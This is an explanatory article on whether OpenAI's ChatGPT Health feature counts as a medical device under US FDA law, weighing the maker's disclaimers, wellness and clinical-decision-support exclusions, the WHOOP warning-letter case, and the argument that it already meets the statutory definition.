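# Is ChatGPT Health a medical device? The regulatory status of a consumer tool "not intended for diagnosis or treatment"

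## What ChatGPT Health is, and what makes software a medical device

ChatGPT Health is the health feature of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. It lets people connect their medical records and the readings from their phones and fitness trackers, so the chatbot can use them to answer questions about a blood test, an upcoming appointment or a training plan. OpenAI announced the feature in January 2026 and opened it to adults in the United States in July, when it also changed the official name to "Health in ChatGPT".

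OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is meant to support medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". This matters because, under American law, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Makers often need its permission before selling a device, and they must report serious injuries afterwards. OpenAI has announced no such permission for ChatGPT Health and offers it as an ordinary consumer service. Some commentators accept this because they think a tool for understanding one's own health information falls outside the device rules. Others argue that software that reads a person's lab results and advises on them is a device, whatever its maker calls it. European regulators start with a similar question about the maker's purpose, but OpenAI has so far not offered the product in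 the European Union or the United Kingdom.

### The product since January 2026

OpenAI set out its plan on 7 January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). ChatGPT Health was then a separate space inside ChatGPT, with its own conversations, files and memories. Users in the United States could import lab results, visit summaries and clinical history by linking their hospital and clinic records through b.well, a company whose network connects to American healthcare providers. iPhone owners could add movement, sleep and activity data from Apple Health. The other apps available included the food diary MyFitnessPal, the lab-test seller Function, Peloton and the grocery service Instacart.

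OpenAI named four main uses: understanding recent test results, preparing for a doctor's appointment, getting advice on diet and exercise, and comparing insurance plans based on one's own pattern of care. Its sample questions were modest, such as "How's my cholesterol trending?" But the announcement also describes more clinical work in the development of the underlying model. More than 260 physicians gave feedback on the model's answers over two years, and OpenAI says they shaped, among other things, how urgently the chatbot encourages people to follow up with a clinician. Advice on when to seek care was therefore part of the design from the start, even though it is not among the four uses.

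OpenAI opened a waitlist and at first admitted only a small group of users, on free and paid plans, from anywhere except the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It gave no reason for the exclusion. On the same day, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) reported that the product would stop short of "formal diagnoses", though OpenAI's own disclaimer does not limit the word "diagnosis" in this way. OpenAI expected to reach all users on the web and iPhone "in the coming weeks", but the wider launch took more than six months and covered one country.

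That launch came on 23 July. More than 70% of early testers' health conversations had taken place in ChatGPT outside the separate health space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). So the company let the chatbot use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. It could take account of a recent injury when suggesting plans for a family weekend, or of an allergy the user hadn't mentioned when helping to choose a restaurant. Users could still connect accounts and browse records in a Health tab. They could link Apple Health, the primary-care company One Medical, Function, and records from hospitals that use Epic or Oracle Health, the two big American record systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

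The July version used GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) had described GPT-5.5 Instant as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its strongest model yet for health.

The redesign makes it harder to say which product the legal question is about. In January, a regulator could have identified a separate product with its own entry point. Since July, the product has been a general chatbot that can read a medical record, and a single conversation may move from a recipe to a potassium level and back.

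At launch, ChatGPT asked before using connected data unless the user had chosen to always allow access. On 14 September, OpenAI changed the default for new connections so that ChatGPT uses the data when relevant without asking each time, except for sensitive actions such as emailing a health-based training plan to someone else. The company explained in its *ChatGPT release notes* that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to drop the prompts. Two weeks later, it let users tap a chart, metric or record, such as a lab result, to get a personalised explanation without typing a question.

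According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT may also send "proactive updates" when new medical records arrive or when it detects a new trend in a user's Apple Health data. The page includes instructions for parents who want to switch Health off on a linked teenager's account, which suggests that access is no longer limited to adults. On 7 October, OpenAI began replacing the models behind ordinary chats with GPT-6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users.

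The latest change is to OpenAI's policy on training with health data. In July OpenAI promised not to train its models on conversations that use connected health information, whatever the user's settings. Its *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November, now allows it to use conversations that refer to the synced data to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI still does not train on the synced data itself. The notice also adds Android's Health Connect to the accounts a user can link. The training policy does not directly affect whether the product is a medical device, but the proactive updates might, because watching a person's readings for a change and raising it unasked is closer to monitoring than answering a question is.

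### The disclaimer and where OpenAI puts it

In its January announcement, OpenAI describes Health as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and says it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

OpenAI's *Service terms* contain a broader version of this disclaimer. Section 9, "Medical Use", describes "Our Services" as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition" and makes users responsible for obeying the law if they use the services in a medical setting. "Our Services" covers far more than ChatGPT Health, including ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product that OpenAI sells to hospitals and other providers. The same terms require users of that product to exercise independent professional judgment when they make decisions about a patient. After the January launch, the law firm Epstein Becker Green quoted almost the same words, but with ChatGPT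 Health as the subject. In the terms as they stood on 13 November 2026, the disclaimer applies to OpenAI's services generally, so it is weaker evidence than the January announcement of what the company intends ChatGPT Health to do.

OpenAI's help pages have differed in how they describe the product. *What is ChatGPT Health?* (2026), the page that was up in June, had the phrase about supporting care but no disclaimer. Its answer to a question about HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of medical records, described the product as "for personal wellness". The newer help page combines the phrase about supporting care with the disclaimer in one sentence, then advises users to get immediate professional help for urgent symptoms. Further down, OpenAI adds that the product is not intended for clinical use and directs doctors and insurers to its professional versions.

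The July announcement omits the disclaimer. In it, OpenAI described ChatGPT as "supporting, not replacing, the care you receive from medical professionals", admitted that it can still make mistakes, and encouraged people to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. But at the launch press briefing, executives told reporters that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and Ashley Alexander, the company's vice president for health products, repeated this when a reporter asked about a lawsuit. The January announcement, which includes the disclaimer, was also still on OpenAI's website at the end of August, under a notice pointing readers to the July launch. The omission in July is therefore not evidence that the company had dropped its position.

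| Where the statement appears | Date | Supports, does not replace, care | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement by OpenAI | 7 January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier help page by OpenAI | June 2026 | Yes | No |
| Launch announcement by OpenAI | 23 July 2026 | Yes | No |
| Press briefing, reported by Fierce Healthcare | July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Newer help page by OpenAI | November 2026 | Yes | Yes |
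| Service terms of OpenAI | 13 November 2026 | No | Yes, for all services |

A maker's promise only to support medical care leaves open whether its product is a device, because many regulated devices support a doctor without replacing one. Examples include blood-pressure cuffs and software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist to check. The disclaimer that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is directly relevant, because those are two of the purposes Congress used to define a device.

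### How American law defines a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the 1938 statute from which the FDA draws most of its powers, defines a medical device. It lists instruments, machines, implants, "contrivances" and any "similar or related article", along with their parts and accessories. An object on that list is a device if it is intended for use in diagnosing disease or other conditions, or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. It is also a device if it is intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. The definition excludes products that work mainly by chemical action in the body, which are usually drugs.

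The list doesn't mention software, but the FDA has for decades treated software as a device when its purpose fits the definition. Congress accepted this approach in 2016, when it excluded certain software functions from the definition, including some for wellness and some for supporting clinicians, and left the status of the rest unchanged.

The disclaimer is narrower than the statutory definition. OpenAI disclaims diagnosis and treatment but does not explicitly disclaim mitigation or prevention, and a product that advises people with high cholesterol on their diet comes fairly close to both. This may matter little in practice, because "treatment" in everyday speech covers much of what the statute means by "mitigation", and because some advice on healthy living falls under the 2016 exclusions. But OpenAI's position would be clearer if it disclaimed every purpose on the statutory list.

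The central word in the definition is "intended". The same object can be a medical device or an ordinary product, depending on what the seller offers it for. The light on a mobile phone is ordinarily a torch, but a company that sells the same light to doctors for examining the inside of the eye is selling a medical device. Congress had a practical reason for basing the definition on the maker's purpose. Almost anything can serve a medical end, from a kitchen scale to a search engine, so a rule based on what people might do with a product would bring many ordinary products under FDA regulation. Knowing the maker's purpose also lets the agency test whether a product safely does what it is offered for.

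The FDA judges a product's intended use from the firm's claims together with other evidence, so a disclaimer counts but need not be conclusive. If the maker's stated purpose alone decided whether a product was a medical device, a company could in principle avoid regulation through the wording of its claims. The dispute over ChatGPT Health is mainly about how much its disclaimer should count.

The Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law institute at Harvard, identifies intended use as the deciding test for medical chatbots and notes that it can apply to each function separately. On that reading, the harmlessness of ChatGPT Health's meal plans and hiking routes would not protect OpenAI if another part of the product were intended for diagnosing or preventing disease. The FDA could regulate that part and consider how the others affect it. This approach works less well for a chatbot than for a product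 with separate modules, because one text box serves every function and the user's question determines which one is used.

### What a device maker must do before and after sale

A device's risk determines how much its maker must prove. Congress created three classes of device in 1976. Class I covers the simplest products, such as tongue depressors and elastic bandages, for which basic rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing are enough. Most of them can go on sale without FDA review. Class II covers products of moderate risk, such as blood-pressure monitors and much diagnostic software. These must also meet "special controls" that the FDA writes for each type, such as a performance test or a warning on the label. Class III covers products, such as pacemakers, that sustain life or could cause serious harm and for which the lighter rules would not give enough assurance of safety.

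Most Class II devices reach the market by clearance, also called the 510(k) route after the section of the Act that governs it. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to sell the device and shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ, as long as the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the data show that the device is as safe and effective. Many makers show equivalence with laboratory tests alone. A device without a suitable predicate can't be cleared this way.

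A maker whose new kind of product has no predicate can ask for De Novo classification if the risk is low or moderate. It must show directly that general controls, with or without special controls, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with its own rules, and later makers can use the first product as their predicate. Consumer software has reached the market this way, including an Apple Watch app that takes an electrocardiogram and checks it for atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the heart's rhythm. The FDA granted the app's De Novo request in 2018, and Apple sells it without a prescription. Its purpose is narrow enough to test by comparing its reading of a heart trace with a cardiologist's.

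Premarket approval, the route for Class III devices, is the most demanding. The maker must prove with valid scientific evidence that its own device is safe and effective, which nearly always means clinical trials, and the FDA normally inspects the manufacturing as well. The agency has not settled how these reviews should work for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess risk, evaluate devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

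Once a device is on sale, its maker has continuing duties. It must register with the FDA, list its products and run a quality system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing the device, testing changes, handling complaints and correcting faults. Since February 2026, the FDA has based its quality system requirements on ISO 13485, the international standard for device manufacturers. When the maker learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it must report this to the FDA within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to protect others. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again.

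The maker of a cleared device must seek a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has agreed in advance to a plan for such changes. OpenAI began replacing the models behind ordinary chats eleven weeks after the July launch. A device maker could replace a model this way, but it would first have to decide whether the new model needed a new clearance and record its reasons.

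ChatGPT Health operates outside this system. OpenAI mentions no FDA submission, clearance or approval in its two announcements, on its help pages or in its terms. As long as the product does not count as a device, the device rules do not require the company to tell the FDA when a user is harmed after following the chatbot's advice, or to investigate such cases and improve the model in response. OpenAI may do so anyway, and its work with physicians suggests that it takes errors seriously.

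The FDA publishes databases of the devices it has cleared, classified through De Novo or approved, and keeps a separate list of devices that use AI, which it does not present as complete. An entry in any of these would show that the agency regards a product as a device, but a product without an entry may or may not be one. It may fall outside the definition, belong to a type that needs no review before sale, or be of a kind against which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. The maker may also be selling a device without the permission it needs, in which case the FDA can send a warning letter and, if that fails, go to court to stop the sales.

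## The case that ChatGPT Health falls outside medical-device rules

People who want the FDA to leave ChatGPT Health alone accept OpenAI's statement that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. They argue that it supplies information, such as what a lab value measures, which questions to raise at an appointment, or how this month's sleep compares with last month's. Patients have long got the same kind of information from medical encyclopedias, search engines and relatives who are nurses, and the FDA regulates none of them as devices. They also argue that regulation would make the product slower and more expensive to offer, which would most hurt the people who find it hardest to see a doctor.

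A product can avoid the medical-device rules in two ways. Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a device, so the FDA cannot apply the rules to it. Other software may well meet the definition, but the FDA has announced that it will not enforce the rules against it because the risk is low. OpenAI could rely on either, though the FDA can withdraw its enforcement policy without Congress acting.

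### The commissioner's remarks

The clearest official support for this view came from Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, in a television interview on 6 January 2026. He said that if a company's device or software is "simply providing information", it can do that without FDA regulation, according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He named ChatGPT and Google as examples and added, "we're not going to outrun that lion". He also said the agency would not try to shut down such a tool over one inaccurate result.

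Makary said a maker must not claim that its product is medical grade, because the FDA does not want people changing their medicines based on a rough estimate. He also said the agency would "guard against major safety concerns", but did not explain what would count as one. He spoke the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, so the ChatGPT he compared to Google was the general chatbot, which was not connected to anyone's hospital records.

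The commissioner's interview remarks do not bind the FDA. Its regulations treat oral statements by staff as informal, a later commissioner may disagree, and the statute has no category for "simply providing information." The remarks are better evidence of the agency's priorities than of the law. The FDA cannot pursue every product that might be a device, and in January 2026 its commissioner had little interest in pursuing this kind.

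On the day of the interview, the FDA also published two revised guidance documents, one on wellness products and one on clinical decision support. Makary presented them as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. They contain much less about chatbots than his remarks suggest. The wellness document does not mention AI, and the other mentions it only in passing, as one method that a developer might describe to doctors. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA had made changes this large without asking for public comment. Guidance does not bind the FDA or the public either, but it puts the agency's current thinking in writing, so a company can plan around it.

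### What regulation would cost users

Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argued in December 2025 that regulating mental-health chatbots as medical devices would make them harder to get. An FDA advisory committee had discussed these chatbots a month earlier. According to the article, a device maker pays a registration fee of $11,423 a year and must produce premarket evidence, risk-management plans and reports after sale. The chatbots are cheap and available at all hours, in a country with too few mental-health professionals, and their makers do not claim to diagnose or treat anything.

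OpenAI could easily pay the fee, but gathering the evidence and waiting for clearance would matter more. Since each new model might need a new clearance, OpenAI might keep health questions on an older one or train the chatbot to decline questions about test results. Users would then go back to search engines, whose results don't account for their other conditions or medicines. Nobody knows how likely this is, but it would harm people who have no doctor's appointment.

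Some of the magazine's reasoning doesn't fit ChatGPT Health well. It relied on the claim that mental-health chatbots offer general coping skills and do not tailor medical interventions to the user, but OpenAI built ChatGPT Health to tailor its answers to the user's own records. The magazine also cited Therabot, a chatbot it credited with reducing depressive symptoms by 51%. That result is a good reason to want people to have access to Therabot, but it also makes Therabot look a lot like a treatment.

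Business groups have made a more cautious version of the argument. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a reply to the FDA's August discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that calibration errors "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, so it was not simply asking for less regulation. It also asked the agency not to use the word "device" for software outside the statutory definition. The Chamber's members include companies that build AI models, so it has an interest in the outcome.

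The definition of a device does not depend on the burden of regulation, so a product that meets it is a device however many people would benefit from leaving it unregulated. The argument about access can influence Congress and how the FDA uses its discretion, but OpenAI would need a different argument to show that its product is not a device.

### Software for a healthy lifestyle

Of the exclusions Congress wrote in 2016, section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the closest to ChatGPT Health's diet and exercise advice. It covers software that its maker intends "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and that is "unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention, or treatment" of a disease. A training plan for a first 10-kilometre run meets both conditions. A diet meant to lower one person's high cholesterol encourages a healthy lifestyle, but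 it is hard to call it unrelated to preventing disease.

The FDA's guidance of 6 January, *General Wellness* (2026), is more lenient than the statute. The agency says it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices, or to enforce the device rules if they are. To qualify, a product's maker must intend it only for general wellness, and the product must present a low risk to the user and to other people.

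The FDA accepts two kinds of wellness claim:

- A maker may offer help with weight, fitness, relaxation, mental sharpness, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function, as long as it does not refer to a disease.
- A maker may refer to a chronic disease if doctors generally accept that healthy living affects it. The claim must then say that the healthy choice "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it.

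One of the agency's examples is a program that tracks calories and helps users keep to a balanced diet, which may help them live well with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The agency does not accept claims to treat or diagnose obesity or to help treat an anxiety disorder.

Software can easily pass the FDA's low-risk test. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without specific controls. A chatbot does none of this. Its risk is giving bad advice, which the FDA's three questions hardly address. In one of its examples, the agency acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate but still treats it as low risk because the maker makes no claim about disease. However, the FDA also says makers should consider whether the agency actively regulates other products of the same type.

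It is harder to argue that ChatGPT Health is intended "only" for wellness uses. The FDA says the guidance does not apply to a product whose intended uses go beyond the wellness uses it describes, and OpenAI lists understanding test results and preparing for doctor's appointments among the main uses of ChatGPT Health. OpenAI once described the product as "for personal wellness" on a help page, and a defender could argue that understanding one's own blood test is part of looking after one's general health. But the guidance includes nothing like understanding a blood test among its wellness uses.

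Judging the product one function at a time, as the statute does, makes the case stronger. The diet plans and training advice then fall outside the device rules, even if other functions don't. The guidance gives the example of a wearable that measures blood glucose to show how the body responds to food. The sensor itself doesn't count as a wellness product because it pierces the skin, but the law firm Covington thinks the example suggests that AI software giving nutritional advice from such a sensor's data could. ChatGPT Health does something similar when it reads a user's Apple Health data and suggests a bedtime.

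### The WHOOP case

The FDA's dealings with WHOOP, a Boston fitness-band maker, show how far the agency's view of wellness products has moved. In 2025 WHOOP was offering, without FDA clearance, a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP told the agency that the feature was not for diagnosis or treatment and that the healthy-lifestyle exclusion covered it.

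The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July rejected both claims. The agency reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so a product that gives one has a medical purpose even if its maker never mentions a disease. It relied on the intended-use regulation, which lets it consider a product's design as well as its maker's words. The feature showed each reading on a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange, and WHOOP's website advertised "medical-grade" insights.

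WHOOP had also published disclaimers. The FDA held that they could not outweigh what the product did by design, and cited people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension as proof that the disclaimers did not work. It also found that the feature was not low risk. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure and delay treatment, and untreated high blood pressure can lead to a stroke or heart attack.

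This reasoning would seriously weaken OpenAI's case. Doctors order cholesterol tests to judge the risk of heart disease, so a cholesterol result is about as closely tied to disease as a blood pressure reading. If that link gave a product a medical purpose, a disclaimer would do little to change that.

WHOOP refused to disable the feature, Bloomberg Law reported in August 2025 (*Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*). Some device lawyers also thought the FDA had overreached. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called its approach aggressive and noted that less than a month before the warning, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told a congressional committee he would like to see all Americans use wearables, including WHOOP's.

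In January 2026 the FDA dropped this reasoning. Its new wellness guidance allows a non-invasive product to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose if the maker intends the figures solely for wellness and meets several other conditions. One example the FDA accepts is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, provided the maker has validated the blood pressure values. Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that the new text "guts" the WHOOP letter, and that the agency had invented the idea of an inherent association without any basis. Covington was unsure whether the FDA still considers some measurements inherently clinical or now looks only at the maker's claims and intended use. The second reading would help OpenAI considerably.

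The FDA ended the case on 17 June with its *Closeout Letter* (2026). The agency said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against Blood Pressure Insights "as modified", citing WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, and the new guidance. It did not withdraw the warning letter or say that the feature was not a device, and it limited the decision to that one product. OpenAI can therefore cite WHOOP as evidence that the FDA has become more tolerant, but the case does not establish that a wellness label keeps a product outside the device definition.

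### The list of disqualifying features

The same part of the guidance that let WHOOP back in also describes what a wellness product must not do. The FDA looks for these features in the user interface and the way the product works, as well as in its advertising and labelling:

- references to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds
- alerts or prompts that recommend or require specific clinical action
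- treatment guidance meant to inform or direct medical management
- claims of clinical accuracy, or claims that the product can replace an authorised device
- statements that the product is for diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease

Any one of them is enough to disqualify a product. The FDA does let a wellness product notify the user that seeing a professional may be helpful. But the notice must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold, and it must not be part of continuing alerts for managing a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, because the notice can advise them to see a professional but can't explain why.

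ChatGPT Health could hardly discuss a blood test within these limits. It names diseases, compares results with thresholds and explains treatments, and users would find it fairly useless otherwise. If the list applies, the wellness guidance covers very little of the product beyond recipes and training plans.

It is debatable whether the list applies to chatbots. It appears among paragraphs about products that measure the body with sensors, and Covington reads all of the January revisions as being about those products, not health chatbots. The list rules out references to specific diseases, yet a few paragraphs earlier the FDA allows makers to say that a product may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. The two passages are easier to reconcile if the list covers only sensor products.

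On the other hand, the sentence that introduces the list refers to "products" without qualification, and ChatGPT Health takes in sensor data through Apple Health. The FDA has not said which interpretation it prefers. If the list's placement were the only issue, I think OpenAI would have the stronger argument for a conversation about a lab report. But even if the list did not apply, the product would still have to meet the requirement that its maker intend it only for wellness.

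### Software that supports clinical decisions

Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives recommendations about a patient's care. The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E), and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads it. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Software must meet four criteria:

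- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give one recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
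- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

ChatGPT Health would often meet the criteria about data. A single lab result in a medical record, such as a potassium level, counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor do not, because the FDA treats such repeated measurements as a pattern.

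The exclusion does not cover ChatGPT Health because Congress wrote it for software that advises health care professionals, and ChatGPT Health advises patients. The FDA says that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". One of its examples is a program that helps a person with diabetes calculate an insulin dose. The agency calls this program a device partly because its user is not a health care professional and partly because the decision is urgent.

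The restriction is sensible because a doctor can check a recommendation against training, experience and the patient in the room, while someone reading about their own kidneys is much less able to notice a mistake. The FDA worries that even doctors will trust a computer's suggestion too readily, a tendency called automation bias. OpenAI's separate product for hospitals, ChatGPT for Healthcare, is intended for health professionals, but it would still have to meet the other criteria.

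The January changes loosened the rules for professional software. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It will do the same for some programs that score risk, including one that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still regulate a program that predicted such an event within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency also seems to expect less detailed explanations of how an algorithm works.

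None of this applies to a consumer product. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) notes that the guidance does not change the agency's separate policies on software for patients. Even for professional software, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental shift toward deregulation.

Software that doesn't qualify for an exclusion still isn't a device unless it meets the general definition, which again depends on what the maker intends. The FDA's sentence about patients makes sense if "recommendations" means recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT Health explains information and leaves recommendations to doctors, but the strength of that argument depends on the answers the chatbot gives. In the same passage, the FDA says it supports wider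 access to decision support for patients and will follow its existing policies on such software. OpenAI's strongest arguments rest on those policies.

### Devices the FDA leaves alone

The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) sorts health software into three groups. Some functions are not devices. Others may be devices, but the FDA exercises enforcement discretion because they pose a low risk. The agency regulates the rest, which could endanger a patient if they malfunctioned. The policy applies equally to phone apps, websites and desktop programs.

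Three of the four main uses that OpenAI gave for ChatGPT Health easily fit this policy. The first is preparing for appointments, and the FDA's examples of software that is not a device include functions that guide patients towards the right questions to ask their doctor. Diet and exercise suggestions for general fitness are not device functions either, and the agency does not enforce device rules against software that coaches people with diabetes or high blood pressure on food, exercise and salt. Comparing insurance plans has no medical purpose, and the FDA treats similar tools for comparing drug prices and paying medical bills as ordinary software.

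The case is harder to make for test results. Software may store and display a lab result and give general background about the test without becoming a device, "unless such function is intended to interpret or analyze" the result. The policy's section on patient education gives the case a little support. Educational software may filter its information to suit a particular patient, and the FDA speaks favorably of patient "empowerment", but such software must not perform "any clinical assessment". Explaining what LDL cholesterol is counts as education, but telling a person what her own LDL means for her heart comes close to an assessment. OpenAI offers the product to help people understand their results, not just view them.

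The examples of enforcement discretion are more useful to OpenAI. The FDA does not enforce the rules against software that takes a checklist of common signs and symptoms and returns a list of possible conditions, with advice on when to consult a professional. It also does not enforce them against software that uses a questionnaire to recommend the right type of health care facility. The FDA repeats both examples on its website, where it acknowledges that such software may be for diagnosing disease. It takes the same approach to software that reports drug interactions based on a patient's diagnosis and current medicines, and to software that gives personal advice on screening and prevention from "well-known and established authorities".

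For years, the FDA has allowed consumer software to suggest what might be wrong with someone and how soon to see a doctor. A defender of ChatGPT Health can fairly ask why a chatbot that does the same should need clearance, particularly as the agency says it looks at what software does and not at the platform. OpenAI's statement that the product supports care without replacing it also has some legal value, because the FDA tolerates coaching software for people with serious conditions on the understanding that the maker does not intend it to replace professional treatment or discourage people from seeking it.

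But the agency says it will still regulate software that analyses a patient's own data and gives patients "patient-specific diagnosis or treatment recommendations". It also regulates software that reads a blood glucose monitor and alerts the user when a reading falls outside a set range. ChatGPT's proactive updates about new trends in Apple Health data are less specific than such alerts, but an update about a worrying heart rate would be similar to one.

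The symptom-checklist example also may not extend to ChatGPT Health. The FDA last revised the policy in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A checklist has fixed questions and a limited set of answers, and its maker can review all of them before release. ChatGPT Health accepts anything the user types, combines it with a medical record and writes a new answer each time. The FDA does not enforce device rules for checklists because it considers them low risk, so the comparison depends on how often the chatbot's advice is wrong.

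OpenAI should not count on the policy staying the same. Covington reported in January that the FDA planned to revise it in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. In September, the FDA's web page *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* still listed 2022 as the latest update. The agency also strongly recommends that makers of any software that may be a device follow its quality system rules, even where it does not enforce them.

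### One question about cholesterol

Suppose a woman of 50 has connected her hospital records to ChatGPT Health and asks whether her latest LDL cholesterol result, 165 mg/dL, is worrying. A helpful answer would probably explain that LDL is the type of cholesterol that builds up in the arteries and that her lab has marked the result as high. It would probably also tell her what the number means given the high blood pressure in her record, suggest changes to her diet and advise her to see her doctor. It might mention statins, the usual drugs for lowering cholesterol.

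The decision-support exclusion doesn't cover any of this, because she is a patient. If her doctor's software took the same result from the same record and produced a list of suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs, the FDA would not consider it a device, as long as the doctor could review the basis for the list. Whether the other two grounds for falling outside the device rules apply depends on the part of the answer.

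| Part of the answer | Healthy-lifestyle exclusion and wellness guidance | FDA software policy |
|---|---|---|
| Explains LDL and repeats the lab's range and "high" mark | Fails: not lifestyle advice | Passes: display and education |
| Says the result adds to her heart risk, given her blood pressure | Fails: an assessment of disease risk | Doubtful: interprets her result |
| Suggests less saturated fat and more exercise | Passes under the guidance if it stands alone | Passes: coaching the FDA tolerates |
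| Advises her to see her doctor within a few weeks | Doubtful: tied to an abnormal result | Probably passes: resembles a symptom checklist |
| Suggests that she start a statin | Fails: treatment advice | Fails: a treatment recommendation to a patient |

The statute and the FDA's guidance treat the diet advice differently. The statutory exclusion probably does not cover it, because advice given in reply to a high cholesterol result is not "unrelated" to preventing disease. The guidance allows a maker to connect a healthy diet with a lower risk of heart disease, and it would protect the same advice in a product that did nothing else. But here the chatbot also interprets her lab result. Its answer refers to a disease and a diagnostic threshold too, which would count against it if the list of disqualifying features applies to chatbots.

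The sentence about her heart risk is the hardest to classify. Repeating the lab's own mark only displays her data, but combining the result with her blood pressure analyses it. OpenAI's best argument is that this resembles the personal prevention advice the FDA already tolerates, provided the chatbot takes it from an established medical guideline. But the FDA's example mentions age, sex and behavioural risk factors, not lab results.

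The regulatory status of a reply about statins depends heavily on its wording. "Doctors often prescribe statins for high LDL" is general information that a user could find in any encyclopedia. "With your numbers, you should be on a statin" recommends treatment to a patient, which the FDA says it regulates. OpenAI can train the model to give the first kind of answer, but the user can always ask, "So should I take one?" Whether the reply stays within what the FDA tolerates then depends on how the model answers.

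## The case that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device

A product is a medical device as soon as it meets the statutory definition, even if the FDA has not declared it one. If ChatGPT Health meets the definition, OpenAI has been responsible for following the device rules since it admitted the first users early in 2026. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a May 2026 article by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile for the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that ChatGPT Health does meet it. Martin was a student fellow at the centre and Peile a second-year law student at Harvard, so their reading is not legally binding. But they base it on a regulation whose first version dates from 1952, and anyone can check their reading against the text.

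### Martin and Peile's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The law asks what a product is intended for, and the maker's own statement does not settle that.
2. The FDA can also consider the product's design, the way the maker distributes it, and what the maker knows about its actual use.
3. People will ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish, because seeing a doctor costs time and money.
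4. OpenAI has built no barriers to stop them. Martin and Peile treat this as a deliberate feature of the design, so they count diagnosis from symptoms, and referral to a doctor, among the intended uses.
5. One function intended for diagnosing or preventing disease is enough to give the FDA authority.

They conclude that the FDA "should be obligated" to act.

The first two steps follow the regulation closely, and the fifth follows from the statute. The third is an assumption, though few people would dispute it.

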